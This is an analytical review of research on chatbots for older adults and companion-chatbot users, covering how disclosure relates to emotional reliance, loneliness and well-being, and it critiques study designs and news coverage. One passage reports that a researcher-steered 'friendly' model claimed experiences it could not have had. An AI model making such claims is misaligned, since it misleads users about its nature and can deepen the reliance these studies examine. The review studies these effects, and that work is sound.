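Researchers at the University of Minnesota took nearly the opposite approach. They argue that an agent's mistakes are more jarring when it closely imitates a person. They built one to chat with older adults about topics that interest them and encourage positive reflection, with questions like the title of their paper, *What Are You Looking Forward to?* (2025). Using questionnaires, researchers' coding and analysis of people's words, they found that this made users enjoy the conversation more and want to keep using the agent. The effect was stronger for some kinds of user than for others.

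People who enjoy talking to an agent will presumably talk to it more, but they won't necessarily confide in it. Someone asked what they are looking forward to will probably mention a visit from the grandchildren and not the biopsy on Thursday. Positive questions may therefore lead people to talk more but disclose fewer painful things, as LISSA's advice to be more cheerful might, and a rise in positive words would not reveal the drop in disclosure.

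Whether that is a drawback depends on what the agent is for. The Minnesota researchers want to help older people stay in their own homes for longer, and Owan, Ferland and colleagues point out in *Conversational Agents for Elderly Users* that loneliness makes this harder. A pleasant chat may be enough to help with that, but a service like CareCall needs users to mention health matters such as the biopsy.

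### When the features that win disclosure also win affection

The features that make older people talk may also make them attached to the agent, since someone who feels remembered and cared for will probably feel closer to it as well. None of the studies measured emotional reliance, and most came no nearer than asking people whether they wanted to continue:

| Agent | Participants | Comparison | Measure of disclosure | Closest measure to attachment |
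|---|---|---|---|---|
| CareCall | 147 callers of unknown age | With and without memory | Readers' codes | Thanks and other reactions |
| PaPeRo i | 7 people over 60 | Before and after it began to disclose | Length of talk, emotional words | None |
| InteLLA | 24 students | None | Self-rated comfort | Wanting to talk again |
| Grandparent and grandchild chatbot | 52 older adults, average age 77 | With and without family news | None | Intention to keep using it |

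The CareCall interviews hint at emotional reliance. An 81-year-old woman always looked forward to its calls and found it more caring than people, since, she said, even your family can't remember everything. A 66-year-old man said he was "a lonely person without any connections" and that its questions meant a lot to him. The 76-year-old who took time to open up put off errands on Tuesday afternoons to avoid missing the call. In the call logs, a woman with leg pain asked CareCall to stay in touch.

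These remarks are not evidence of reliance. People also stay in for a favorite radio program, and a weekly call that averages a minute and a half can hardly displace family or friends. The man without connections is the more worrying case, because he has nobody for the calls to displace. The relevant question for him is how he would feel if the municipality canceled the service. The researchers could have asked him this, and any similar study could easily include the question.

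Removing the memory would be a poor way to prevent attachment. People who had the version without memory gave fewer details about their health, and some were hurt or annoyed when it asked about things they had already explained. CareCall's other limits seem more promising: the service sets the time of each call, the conversation ends after 15 exchanges, and an officer can step in. An agent with the same memory would carry a greater risk if it were available all night and its maker earned more the longer people talked, even if its users disclosed the same things.

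### Keeping a confidence or passing it on

It also matters who receives what people disclose. InteLLA uses what people say to continue its conversations with them. CareCall does this too, but public officers also receive its recordings. A third kind of agent passes what people tell it to their families, which might strengthen their ties with other people rather than with the agent.

In *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent–Grandchild Relationships*, Mitsuno, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built partly because they feared that isolated people would come to depend on a chatbot as their only conversation partner. The agent messaged grandparents and grandchildren separately on LINE, Japan's most popular messaging app. Several times a day, it asked about sleep, lunch, where they were, how their day had gone and what they had planned. If a grandmother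 said she was at home cleaning the shoe rack, it might reply that her grandson had also spent time at home the other day.

The ten-day experiment involved 52 pairs of people who lived apart. The older adults were 77 on average, and 42 were women. In half the pairs, the chatbot passed on news, which each person received about 12 times on average. In the other half, it chatted without sharing anything.

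News of a grandchild seemed to make the older adults more attentive to the chatbot. The chatbot sent a reminder whenever someone left a message unanswered for six hours. The typical older adult needed one reminder without news of a grandchild and none with it. But those who got news did not reply significantly faster on average or express a stronger intention to keep using the chatbot. The grandchildren showed no clear difference on any of these measures.

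The evidence that families grew closer is mixed. On a scale that represents closeness as overlapping circles, neither generation reported a significant change. But when asked in their own words how their connection had changed, 14 of the 26 older adults who received news described an improvement, compared with 4 of the 26 who didn't. The figures for grandchildren were 16 and 6. One grandparent wrote that the news "made me want to see them." Independent coders classified the answers without knowing which group each person was in.

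One reason for the disagreement may be that the analysis of the scales included too few people to detect a modest effect. The researchers excluded 23 of the 52 older adults from it because they failed an attention check that told them to choose a particular answer. The written answers include everyone, but the question invited people to look for a change, and those who had been getting news had an obvious one to report. Anxiety fell in both groups, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether anxiety would have fallen anyway.

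Mitsuno and colleagues did not count visits or phone calls, though doing so would test their idea better. A grandmother who learns from the chatbot that her grandson is well and has eaten lunch might phone him to ask about it, or she might feel that she no longer needs to. In the second case, she would be relying on the chatbot to keep in touch with her family, and losing it would hurt her more than losing an ordinary chatbot.

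They also kept to light subjects, and people knew from the start that the chatbot might repeat what they said. This works for topics like shoe racks and pasta, but an older person might not mention a fall, a debt or a bad diagnosis at all if a grandson could hear about it. People would probably tell more to an agent that kept their conversations private, but nobody who could help would know unless the agent persuaded them to tell someone. Mitsuno and colleagues say that an agent handling more private matters would have to let people decide in detail what it shares.

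Researchers at the University of Tsukuba asked older people what they would want a robot to do with the things they tell it. The robot carries messages between people, including things an older person has disclosed to it. Participants preferred to have it ask for support on their behalf, conceal what they had said, or keep a record. Robots that offered these options considerably reduced people's anxiety. An older woman could tell such a robot about a fall and have it ask her daughter for a grab rail, or tell it about a quarrel and have it say nothing. The choice is harder when she wants to conceal something that affects her safety, such as a third fall. A family member who heard about it might break the confidence, and the robot's designers have to decide in advance whether the robot should.

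## Character.AI users: disclosure, companionship and well-being

Unlike CareCall, the American chatbot platform Character.AI lets people talk all night to as many characters as they like. They can write their own characters or choose from those other users have written, including romantic partners, fictional heroes, mentors and therapists. In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the platform and analyzed 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of them donated.

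In the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those more willing to disclose. Among the other users, willingness to disclose had almost no connection with well-being. Several news reports treated the study as a warning against confiding in chatbots, which is broader than its main result. Very few of the participants were over 50.

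### Who counts as a companionship user

Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. The sample therefore excludes people who soon stopped using it, whether because it made them miserable or because they no longer needed it.

The researchers identified companionship use in three ways. They asked people to choose their main use from a list, and 11.8% (about 133 people) chose the social or relational option over entertainment, productivity or curiosity. They also asked people to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, then used the language model GPT-4o to sort the descriptions. A description could fit several categories, so "friend and tool" counted as both companionship and productivity. By this measure,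 51.1% were companionship users. For people who donated chats, the researchers used language models to summarize and classify each session, then calculated the share of each person's sessions that were for companionship.

The jump from 11.8% to 51.1% may mean that many people come to use chatbots as companions without intending to, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But the keyword question gave four examples, "friend, system, partner, tool", two of which suggest companionship. Someone who plays fantasy games with a character might well write "friend" for lack of a better word.

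Each person's well-being score was their average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with six statements about life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging. The typical score was about 4.8. People who named companionship as their main use scored 0.48 points lower than others of the same age, gender and relationship status who had used the platform for as long and as intensively. The other two measures of companionship were also associated with lower well-being.

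### Measuring disclosure with a questionnaire

Zhang and colleagues measured willingness to disclose by asking people to rate seven statements from 1 to 7, rather than by counting pronouns or emotion words. Average ratings ranged from 4.50, for feeling more comfortable disclosing to a character of the opposite gender, to 5.49, for "I feel less shy when communicating with a character chatbot."

Most of these statements compare disclosing to a chatbot with something else, presumably talking to people, as when a person finds the chatbot "easier". Someone who confides in everyone, chatbots included, could therefore get a low score because the chatbot makes no difference to them, while someone very shy with people could get a high score without having told a chatbot anything very private. The scale probably measures some shyness as well as disclosure, and shy people may be less happy for reasons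 unrelated to Character.AI.

The researchers also used the language model Llama 3-70B to grade disclosures in the donated messages as high or low. It agreed with three human annotators 92% of the time on average. Some of its instructions would suit older speakers badly, though. They class personal details such as age and location as high disclosure but exclude passing remarks such as "I am so tired", so an 81-year-old would count as disclosing a lot if she mentioned her age, but not if she said she was tired.

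### What people told the characters

In donated chats with high disclosure, the most common subject was emotional distress (60.8%), followed by a desire for romantic connection (41.4%), current life difficulties (31.5%), suicidal thoughts (18.0%) and substance use (17.5%). Examples in the article's supplement include a recent bereavement, physical abuse and having nobody to turn to. Low-disclosure chats covered subjects such as philosophical outlook, gaps in the person's knowledge, careers and pets.

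About four in five of the people who donated their chats seem to have sought emotional and social support at least once. This is a much weaker claim than the widely repeated one, from Zhang and colleagues' preprint, that 80.3% of donated sessions involved seeking such support. The preprint also reports romantic role-play in 68.0% of sessions. Both figures are almost certainly shares of donors, not sessions, because that version of the study had 244 donors and all six percentages in its list of topics correspond exactly to a whole number of people out of 244 (80.33%, for example, is 196 people).

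Role-play makes even this hard to interpret. One of the supplement's examples of support-seeking is a user who wants the strength "to carry on their legacy" in "an ongoing conflict", which sounds more like part of a fantasy story than a problem in the user's own life. The model grading disclosure was instructed to leave out anything a user said purely as a fictional character, but people often use a story to talk about themselves, and a transcript may not show when they are doing so.

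The donors were also not typical users. According to the supplement, people were more likely to donate if they were more willing to disclose, and less likely if they had higher well-being. Donors could also remove sensitive passages before donating. The sample may therefore overrepresent people who confide a lot while missing some of the most private things they said.

### How the slope turns negative

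Zhang and colleagues fitted a model in which the link between disclosure and well-being could differ between people who named companionship as their main use and everyone else. The coefficients were −0.28 for companionship, 0.08 for disclosure, and −0.38 for the interaction between them. The disclosure scores appear to be in standard deviations from the average, so −0.28 is the gap in well-being between the two groups when disclosure is average.

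For someone with a different main use, a disclosure score one standard deviation higher goes with well-being 0.08 points higher. For a companionship user the interaction is added, which gives 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30. These are the resulting predictions, in points above or below a person with average disclosure who uses Character.AI mainly for something else:

| Main use | Low disclosure (one standard deviation below average) | Average disclosure | High disclosure (one standard deviation above average) |
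|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, productivity or curiosity | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Companionship | +0.02 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Difference | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |

Among users who are reluctant to disclose, companionship users are predicted to have about the same well-being as other users. Among those most willing to disclose, their predicted well-being is two-thirds of a point lower, slightly more than the difference of about half a point between single users and those in a relationship.

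The slope of −0.30 applies to only 11.8% of the sample. The other 88.2% have a slope of 0.08, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and too small to matter much. Weighting the two slopes by group size gives roughly +0.04, so across the whole sample, people who were more willing to disclose were not worse off.

The interaction also depends on the definition of companionship. When Zhang and colleagues grouped people by how they described the relationship instead of by their stated main use, the interaction shrank to −0.11 and was no longer significant (p = 0.185). The slope for the roughly 578 people who described a companion was therefore close to zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a limited sample size may explain this, but both analyses used the same survey, and an interaction is normally easier to detect when the groups are nearly equal in size than when they are split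 133 to 998.

Disclosure may go with low well-being only in people who mainly want company, and the descriptions may mix them with many casual users. The larger figure may also be partly due to chance, since it depends on about 133 people. The third measure, companionship taken from the chats, can't resolve this because the same model did not reach a stable solution when the researchers used it. The disclosure score in these models comes from the questionnaire, so none of them tests whether people who revealed more in their messages were worse off.

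### Intensity and signs of reliance

The study's intensity scale overlaps with emotional reliance, which the study has no separate scale for. Besides time spent and the number of chatbots a person could confide in, the intensity scale covers feeling out of touch after a while without the characters (an average of 3.59 out of 7) and being sorry if they were no longer available (5.01). It also includes pride in telling people about using them, which has little to do with reliance.

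In the sample as a whole, more intense users had higher well-being. In an early version of the analysis, the slope was 0.29 for people whose main use was something other than companionship, and the interaction for companionship users was −0.30. The slope for companionship users was therefore about zero (0.29 − 0.30), meaning that their well-being was no lower with more intense use. The gap between the groups widened with intensity only because well-being was higher among intensive users in the other group. These figures don't support the researchers' heading, which states that well-being is lower the more intense the companionship use.

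Some individual accounts come much closer to emotional reliance. When Zhang and colleagues asked about negative effects, one person recalled having "felt uneasy" when unable to talk to a character called Wilson. Another used to refresh the page obsessively whenever the site went down. A third wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore." Others said that the characters had eased their loneliness or panic attacks, and one described gaining something like a new friend after losing a close friend. The supplement does not give these people's ages or the frequency of such experiences, and many users reported no harm.

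### How the result became a warning

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account, says opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. It also says participants who were more willing to share sensitive information tended to have lower well-being, and does not limit this to people who came for companionship. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) repeats the point and says the researchers analyzed conversations from over 1,000 users, but fewer than a quarter of the participants had donated any.

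According to the summary at the top of Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, people with few social ties felt lonelier "after" seeking support, but the researchers asked about loneliness only once, so they could not have seen it rise. In China, the news site 凤凰网 ran the headline *千万别随便跟AI掏心窝子，斯坦福研究揭露了一个扎心真相* (2026), advising readers not to pour their hearts out to AI. *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, classed the findings as harm that chatbots had "directly led to", though the database carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

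Some of the journalists' claims have a basis in the preprint. Its title used the word "influence" to describe how relationships with chatbots relate to well-being, and its text at one point links greater willingness to disclose with lower well-being in general, shortly after reporting that disclosure alone had no significant association with well-being. The journal version has a more neutral title and states explicitly that the data cannot establish causes.

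The claim about isolated people has even weaker support. Stanford HAI reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks. In the early version of the preprint, people with fewer confidants were less happy, by about half a point for each standard deviation. But among people with few confidants, more intense users were happier than less intense ones, and the difference was larger than among people with many confidants (slopes of about 0.35 and 0.13). Companionship use was also not reliably worse for isolated people on any of the three measures. These figures therefore don't suggest that intense use was the reason isolated users were less happy.

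### Does confiding make people unhappy, or do unhappy people confide?

Someone who believes that confiding causes the harm can argue that a chatbot character can't confide in return as a friend would, and that it may respond badly to a confession of suicidal thoughts. A person who has already told the chatbot may then put off telling a doctor or a friend. This view would explain why the harm would appear only in people who came for companionship, because someone who mentions a divorce while writing a detective story isn't relying on the chatbot for comfort.

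The opposite explanation fits the numbers just as well. Unhappy people have more distress to disclose, and those who can't tell anyone else may go to a chatbot for company and find it easier to talk to. Ease of disclosure may have little to do with how life is going for people who play games on Character.AI, but it could be highest in the loneliest of those who went there for company. That would produce a negative interaction even if the chats did no harm or helped a little.

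This explanation is more plausible because half of the well-being score's six statements are about loneliness, support and belonging. Lonely people will score low on these and also have a reason to want a companion, which may account for part of the −0.48.

Two theories describe how this might work over time. According to the social compensation hypothesis, people with few human ties look for a substitute source of connection. In social substitution, the chatbot then takes the place of people, because the user gives it time and confidences that would have gone to a friend. Both theories can apply to the same person, who might turn to a chatbot after a bereavement and later stop returning a neighbor's calls.

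Zhang and colleagues tested whether people use chatbots to compensate for having few confidants by asking how many relatives and friends they felt able to talk to about private matters. Those with fewer were more willing to disclose to chatbots and somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main use. The link with disclosure is weak, with one standard deviation fewer confidants corresponding to a tenth of a standard deviation more willingness (a coefficient of −0.10). The link also fits substitution, because a person who gets used to telling a chatbot everything may end up with fewer people to confide in. However, intensity of use was unrelated to the number of confidants, which is some evidence against the idea that time with a chatbot simply displaces friends.

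A single survey can't separate these explanations because it doesn't show who was unhappy or isolated before they started using chatbots. Controlling for age, gender and relationship status doesn't solve this, because depression, illness or a recent death could lead both to low well-being and to confiding in a chatbot. Researchers would have to follow people from before they started, or assign them to use chatbots in different ways. A year-long study that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* suggests that the influence runs both ways. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used random assignment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, when they had ChatGPT users, most of whom used AI mainly for productivity, give it up for two weeks.

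The Stanford researchers themselves call the net effect of AI companionship an open empirical question in *AI Companions* (Hancock, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They wrote the paper with two Anthropic employees after a workshop that included several chatbot companies.

### What it can tell us about people over 60

Three-quarters of the participants were 35 or younger:

| Age | Share of participants | Approximate number |
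|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 41.8% | 473 |
| 26–35 | 32.7% | 370 |
| 36–50 | 18.7% | 211 |
| Over 50 | 6.8% | 77 |

Zhang and colleagues asked for people's exact ages but report neither the maximum age nor a separate figure for those over 60. If the 77 people over 50 named companionship as often as everyone else, only about nine of them were companionship users. Nine people are too few to show whether the link between disclosure and well-being is the same at 70 as at 25, and the published models don't test whether it changes with age. Older users were also slightly less likely to donate their chats, so the topics in the donated conversations are mainly those of younger people.

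The models control for age. Older users scored slightly higher on intensity, willingness to disclose and well-being, with coefficients of 0.01 or 0.02, apparently per year of age. At 0.01 a year, a 65-year-old would score about 0.4 standard deviations higher on willingness to disclose than an otherwise similar 25-year-old, although rounding alone means the difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. But with so few people over 50, the coefficients mostly reflect differences between users in their twenties, thirties and forties. Applying them to 65-year-olds assumes that the trend continues in a straight line.

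The result for disclosure also seems to conflict with the Elon University survey, in which people aged 45 or over were less likely than younger people to tell AI things they would not tell others. The samples may explain the difference, because Elon's respondents included many people who had used AI only a little for personal matters, whereas everyone in this study had used a character platform for more than a month. Few older people do that, and those who do may be unusually comfortable confiding in a chatbot or have unusually few other people to talk to.

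The finding most likely to apply to older adults is that people with fewer confidants are readier to disclose to a chatbot, because that doesn't depend on being young. A widow whose two closest friends have died has an obvious reason to try one. It is harder to guess whether she would feel worse for it. If she is housebound at 85, she may miss fewer chances to meet people by spending evenings with a character than a 25-year-old would. But if she stopped phoning her one remaining friend because she had the chatbot, she would have fewer ways to replace that friend than the 25-year-old would.

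## The four-week ChatGPT trial and the measurement of dependence

The Character.AI users decided for themselves how much to confide. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) partly controlled this by randomly assigning conversation topics to 981 adults who talked to ChatGPT for four weeks. People assigned personal topics ended up very slightly less dependent on it than people who could talk about anything. A British trial with twice as many participants found more "reliance" among those who discussed emotional subjects. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams counted different things as dependence.

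### Gratitude, history or anything at all

Seven of the eleven researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They asked participants to talk to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of topic and three versions of the chatbot.

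The personal group received a new prompt each day, such as a request for ChatGPT to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal group's prompts covered subjects such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the open group chose their own subjects. One version of ChatGPT used only text. The other two used only speech, one with a professional manner and the other with a more expressive and emotionally engaging one.

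The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use (compulsive use that does harm). The dependence scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Dependence in this sense is close to emotional reliance, but a separate measure covers the displacement of other people.

The table shows the main results after four weeks, adjusted for participants' initial scores, age, gender and daily time with ChatGPT. A dash means the researchers reported no clear effect.

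| Comparison | Loneliness | Socializing | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics rather than open ones | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Neutral voice rather than text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Talking about personal topics lowered dependence very slightly. If the figures are in scale points, as they appear to be, the drop of 0.06 is about a twelfth of the standard deviation in people's initial scores. The rise in loneliness was smaller, at about one twenty-fifth of a standard deviation. Both differences were smaller among people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day.

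The trial could also have missed an early effect. Participants first answered the dependence questions after a week of using the chatbot, and averaged 1.45 out of 5. If personal topics had made people more dependent in the first few days, adjusting for that score would have hidden much of the increase.

Another difficulty is that people in the open group could be as personal as they liked, so one of them might have told ChatGPT about a divorce every night while someone in the personal group listed things to be grateful for. The comparison is therefore between assigned personal topics and a free choice of topic, rather than between disclosing and not disclosing. The non-personal group would make a cleaner contrast with the personal group. Among heavier users, dependence rose more steeply in the non-personal group than in the open group (by an additional 0.05), so people can apparently become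 dependent on a chatbot without being asked for anything private.

### Time, voice and age

Participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, with individual averages ranging from about one minute to nearly 28. Those who spent longer were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent at the end of the month. But the trial did not randomly assign how long people talked, and isolated people may talk longer because they already need the conversation. Adjusting for participants' initial scores only partly solves this problem, because a short questionnaire measures dependence imperfectly and people's circumstances can change during the month. Randomly assigning half the participants to talk for five minutes a day and the other half for thirty would be a much better test.

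People who spoke with ChatGPT used it for longer each day than those who typed (5.56 minutes with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, compared with 4.35 for text), but they were less dependent at the same level of use. This advantage shrank with heavier use. Longer daily use was associated with less socializing and more problematic use among people who used the neutral voice than among those who typed.

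On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that the season or a holiday could explain either change, because every group used a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either using a companion chatbot or, as a control, playing word games. It found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment with 12,365 French adults, which found that talking to chatbots may leave people lonelier, even though they thought the conversations went better than they would have with a person.

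The MIT and OpenAI trial provides little evidence about older adults. Its participants had a mean age of 39.9, and only 112 were 56 or over. The paper's text reports that older users became more dependent, with a coefficient of 0.02, but its tables show no significant effect of age. Even if the coefficient is right, it is based mostly on people in their twenties to fifties. There are reasons to expect some difference by age. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), who surveyed 277 users of AI companions, argue that people's use of intimacy to cope with loneliness varies with age and attachment style.

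### When disclosure is part of the score

Fang and colleagues' dependence scale has questions about distress and need. Other scales also have questions about disclosure, which makes them unsuitable for testing whether disclosure leads to dependence.

The LLM-D12 is a questionnaire about dependency on large language models. It gives separate scores for instrumental dependency, which means relying on the model to get things done, and relationship dependency, which means treating the model as company. One item covers sharing details of one's private life with the model, and another covers seeing the model solely as a tool. Agreeing with the second item lowers the score.

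A woman who tells a chatbot about her marriage will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical woman who doesn't, whether or not she would miss the chatbot. Suppose a scale adds up six uncorrelated items with equal variance. Each item will still have a correlation of about 0.41 (one divided by the square root of six) with the total, because the total includes it. A researcher who compared disclosure with that total would find an apparent link between disclosure and dependency even if the two were unrelated.

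Researchers can avoid this overlap by leaving out the disclosure item, and any other item that measures much the same thing, when they test for a link between disclosure and dependence. The item can still help with other tasks, such as finding people who have a close relationship with a chatbot. But if researchers report only the total score, nobody else can remove the overlapping items from it.

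The two subscores do help to distinguish heavy use from emotional reliance. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), people who used language models several times a day had higher instrumental dependency than those who used them less than daily, but their relationship dependency was no different. (Treated as a continuous measure, frequency was related to both.)

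In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the amount, depth and honesty of people's disclosures separately from attachment and withdrawal, meaning unpleasant feelings when use stops. They found that engagement was among the factors most strongly associated with a companion's psychological impact on its user. However, they adopted a definition of engagement that includes "mutual information disclosure", so part of this association may reflect disclosure.

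### A more personal subject or a friendlier model

The British trial measured disclosure and reliance with separate questions. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They randomly assigned participants either to discuss their emotional and personal well-being or to debate British policy, with 25 topics to choose from in either case. They also randomized whether the model remembered earlier conversations and how friendly it was.

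To vary the friendliness, the researchers added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity as it processed text. With the full pattern added, the model was warm, talked about itself and claimed experiences it could not have had. With the pattern subtracted, it was cold and formal. This method gave them five versions of one model. Participants could not easily change a version's assigned manner through conversation, as they might have been able to if the researchers had instructed the model to be friendly.

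Every Friday, participants rated how far they agreed with statements about the AI, from 0 to 100. These are the average differences, in points:

| Measure | Emotional rather than political topics | Friendly rather than distant model |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +6.66 | +2.47 |
| Reliance | +8.61 | +2.71 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +3.52 | +10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | None reported | +6.04 |

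The friendly model made people sadder when the conversations ended, though it made them only slightly more comfortable disclosing. Emotional topics increased that comfort more but apparently didn't increase sadness, which suggests that disclosure was not the main cause of separation distress.

Reliance in this study mostly reflects usefulness, so its increase conflicts less with the preceding result than it seems to. Kirk and colleagues measured it by combining two statements, one about wishing to talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, and one about having used its information or acted on its advice. A man who asks how to sleep better and then gives up coffee in the evening has acted on its advice, whereas a man who spends ten minutes arguing with it about rail policy has no advice to act on. Neither statement covers whether the person would be distressed without the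 AI.

The two trials had roughly similar results on distress. Personal or emotional topics slightly lowered dependence in the American trial and had no reported effect on sadness in the British one.

Disclosure and reliance both increased over the month. The difference between the emotional and political groups in comfort with disclosure grew from 4.15 points in the first week to 9.26 in the fourth, and the difference in reliance grew from 7.21 to 10.06. The researchers assigned topics, not disclosure, so these results don't establish that growing disclosure produced growing reliance. Talking about one's health every day could have increased both separately. The disclosure question measured comfort, so a person could score 100 without having revealed anything.

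Sadness rose too, by an average of 1.92 points a week, mainly because of the final week, when participants were about to lose both the AI and paid work at £12 an hour. Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested behavior by letting people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (65.6 compared with 35.9). People who had used the AI for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as those in a separate study of 1,506 adults, who had a single session, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

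The researchers also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, and found this pattern, which they treat as a sign of dependency, in 23.0% of participants. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people assigned to emotional rather than political topics, one for every 23 assigned to friendly rather than distant models, and one for every 11 assigned to both emotional topics and friendly models.

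I would be wrong to treat that 23.0% as the share who became dependent, though.

The published percentages imply that wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. If the two changes were independent, about 28% of participants would show both, which is more than the 23.0% the trial found. Many of those 23.0% may have had ratings that drifted slightly. The differences between randomly assigned groups are better evidence, because drift should affect all the groups alike.

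A month of conversation did little for people's well-being. The friendly model improved their mood right after a session, but this effect shrank over time, and by the end of the month the model had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics finished with marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional-topics group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people who discussed emotional topics missed a benefit more than they were directly harmed.

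Memory mattered less than one would expect from the CareCall interviews. Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but being remembered had few effects. But these were paid volunteers with plenty of other things to do, and a weekly caller that remembers a bad leg may mean more to someone who hears from nobody else. The sample matched the census on age, so it should include several hundred people over 60, though the main results do not report them separately.

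### Following people for a year

Four weeks may be too short for a chatbot habit to displace a friendship. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. In each of four surveys, they reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months.

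Which came first, chatbot use or loneliness, depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, the influence seemed to run only the other way, with people who felt less connected later using chatbots more. No single measure showed both effects, so the results do not establish a vicious circle in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to more loneliness.

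Dropout makes the results less certain. Of the 2,149 people who took part, 979 completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih. Those who left may have included people who became very lonely, or who made new friends and lost interest in the subject. The participants were 40 years old on average. The study measured how often people used chatbots socially, not how much they disclosed to them or relied on them.

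In a smaller but closer study, Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. About three-quarters stayed to the end. At first, people saw the new chatbot differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Their views of their own companion also strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot. Much of how people relate to a chatbot seems to come from the people themselves, which may help explain why one person grows fond of a simple program while another is bored by a sophisticated one.

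### The case against attachment and addiction

A 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies and concluded that they do not establish true attachment to chatbots or a distinct addiction to them.

The skeptics base their argument about attachment on the word's meaning in psychology. People seek out an attachment figure when they are frightened, feel bolder knowing the figure is there and protest when it leaves. Questionnaire items about feeling close to a chatbot, or being sorry when a conversation ends, cover only a small part of this, and people are also sorry when a good television series ends. The convergence in Hwang and colleagues' study also supports the skeptics, because a bond with a particular partner should not carry over so readily to a generic program within three weeks.

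Addiction normally involves losing control over a habit, returning to it after trying to stop and continuing despite serious harm. Questionnaires adapted from research on drugs or gambling can make ordinary enthusiasm look like a disorder, since a keen gardener also thinks about the garden a lot and feels restless in winter. Some developers of dependency scales agree that they are not measuring addiction. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) explains that the LLM-D12 does not require relapse or total loss of control and is not meant for diagnosis, though the paper suggests that the habits the scale measures may come before an addiction.

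The trials further support the skeptics. In the American trial, dependence started near the bottom of the scale. A companion chatbot had no overall social effect compared with word games, and in the British trial, the friendly model caused no discernible harm to emotional or social health.

Other researchers think the word "addiction" is justified. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which users are drawn to finding things out. If they are right, a single dependence score groups together people with very different problems, and confiding would presumably matter most in the companionship type. The researcher Julian De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, affirm users and rarely reject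 them. According to Harvard's D3 Institute, he thinks such attachment is not always harmful but can cause anxiety when a companion responds inconsistently.

The skeptics are persuasive on addiction, and their objection to the attachment scales seems right. But people can rely on a chatbot emotionally without being addicted or attached to it. A widower who needs a voice in the evening would accept any voice, and he may never have lost control of his chatbot use. Average scores from four weeks of five-minute chats can't rule out a small number of people like him. To find out how common such reliance is, researchers could take a chatbot away from its users for two weeks, offer some of them a different one, and record how everyone sleeps, whom they phone and whether they ask for the first one back.

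### What companies look for

Companies can examine real conversations on a larger scale than academic researchers can. *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on chatgpt* (2025), the companion study to the MIT and OpenAI trial, used software to search more than 4 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users.

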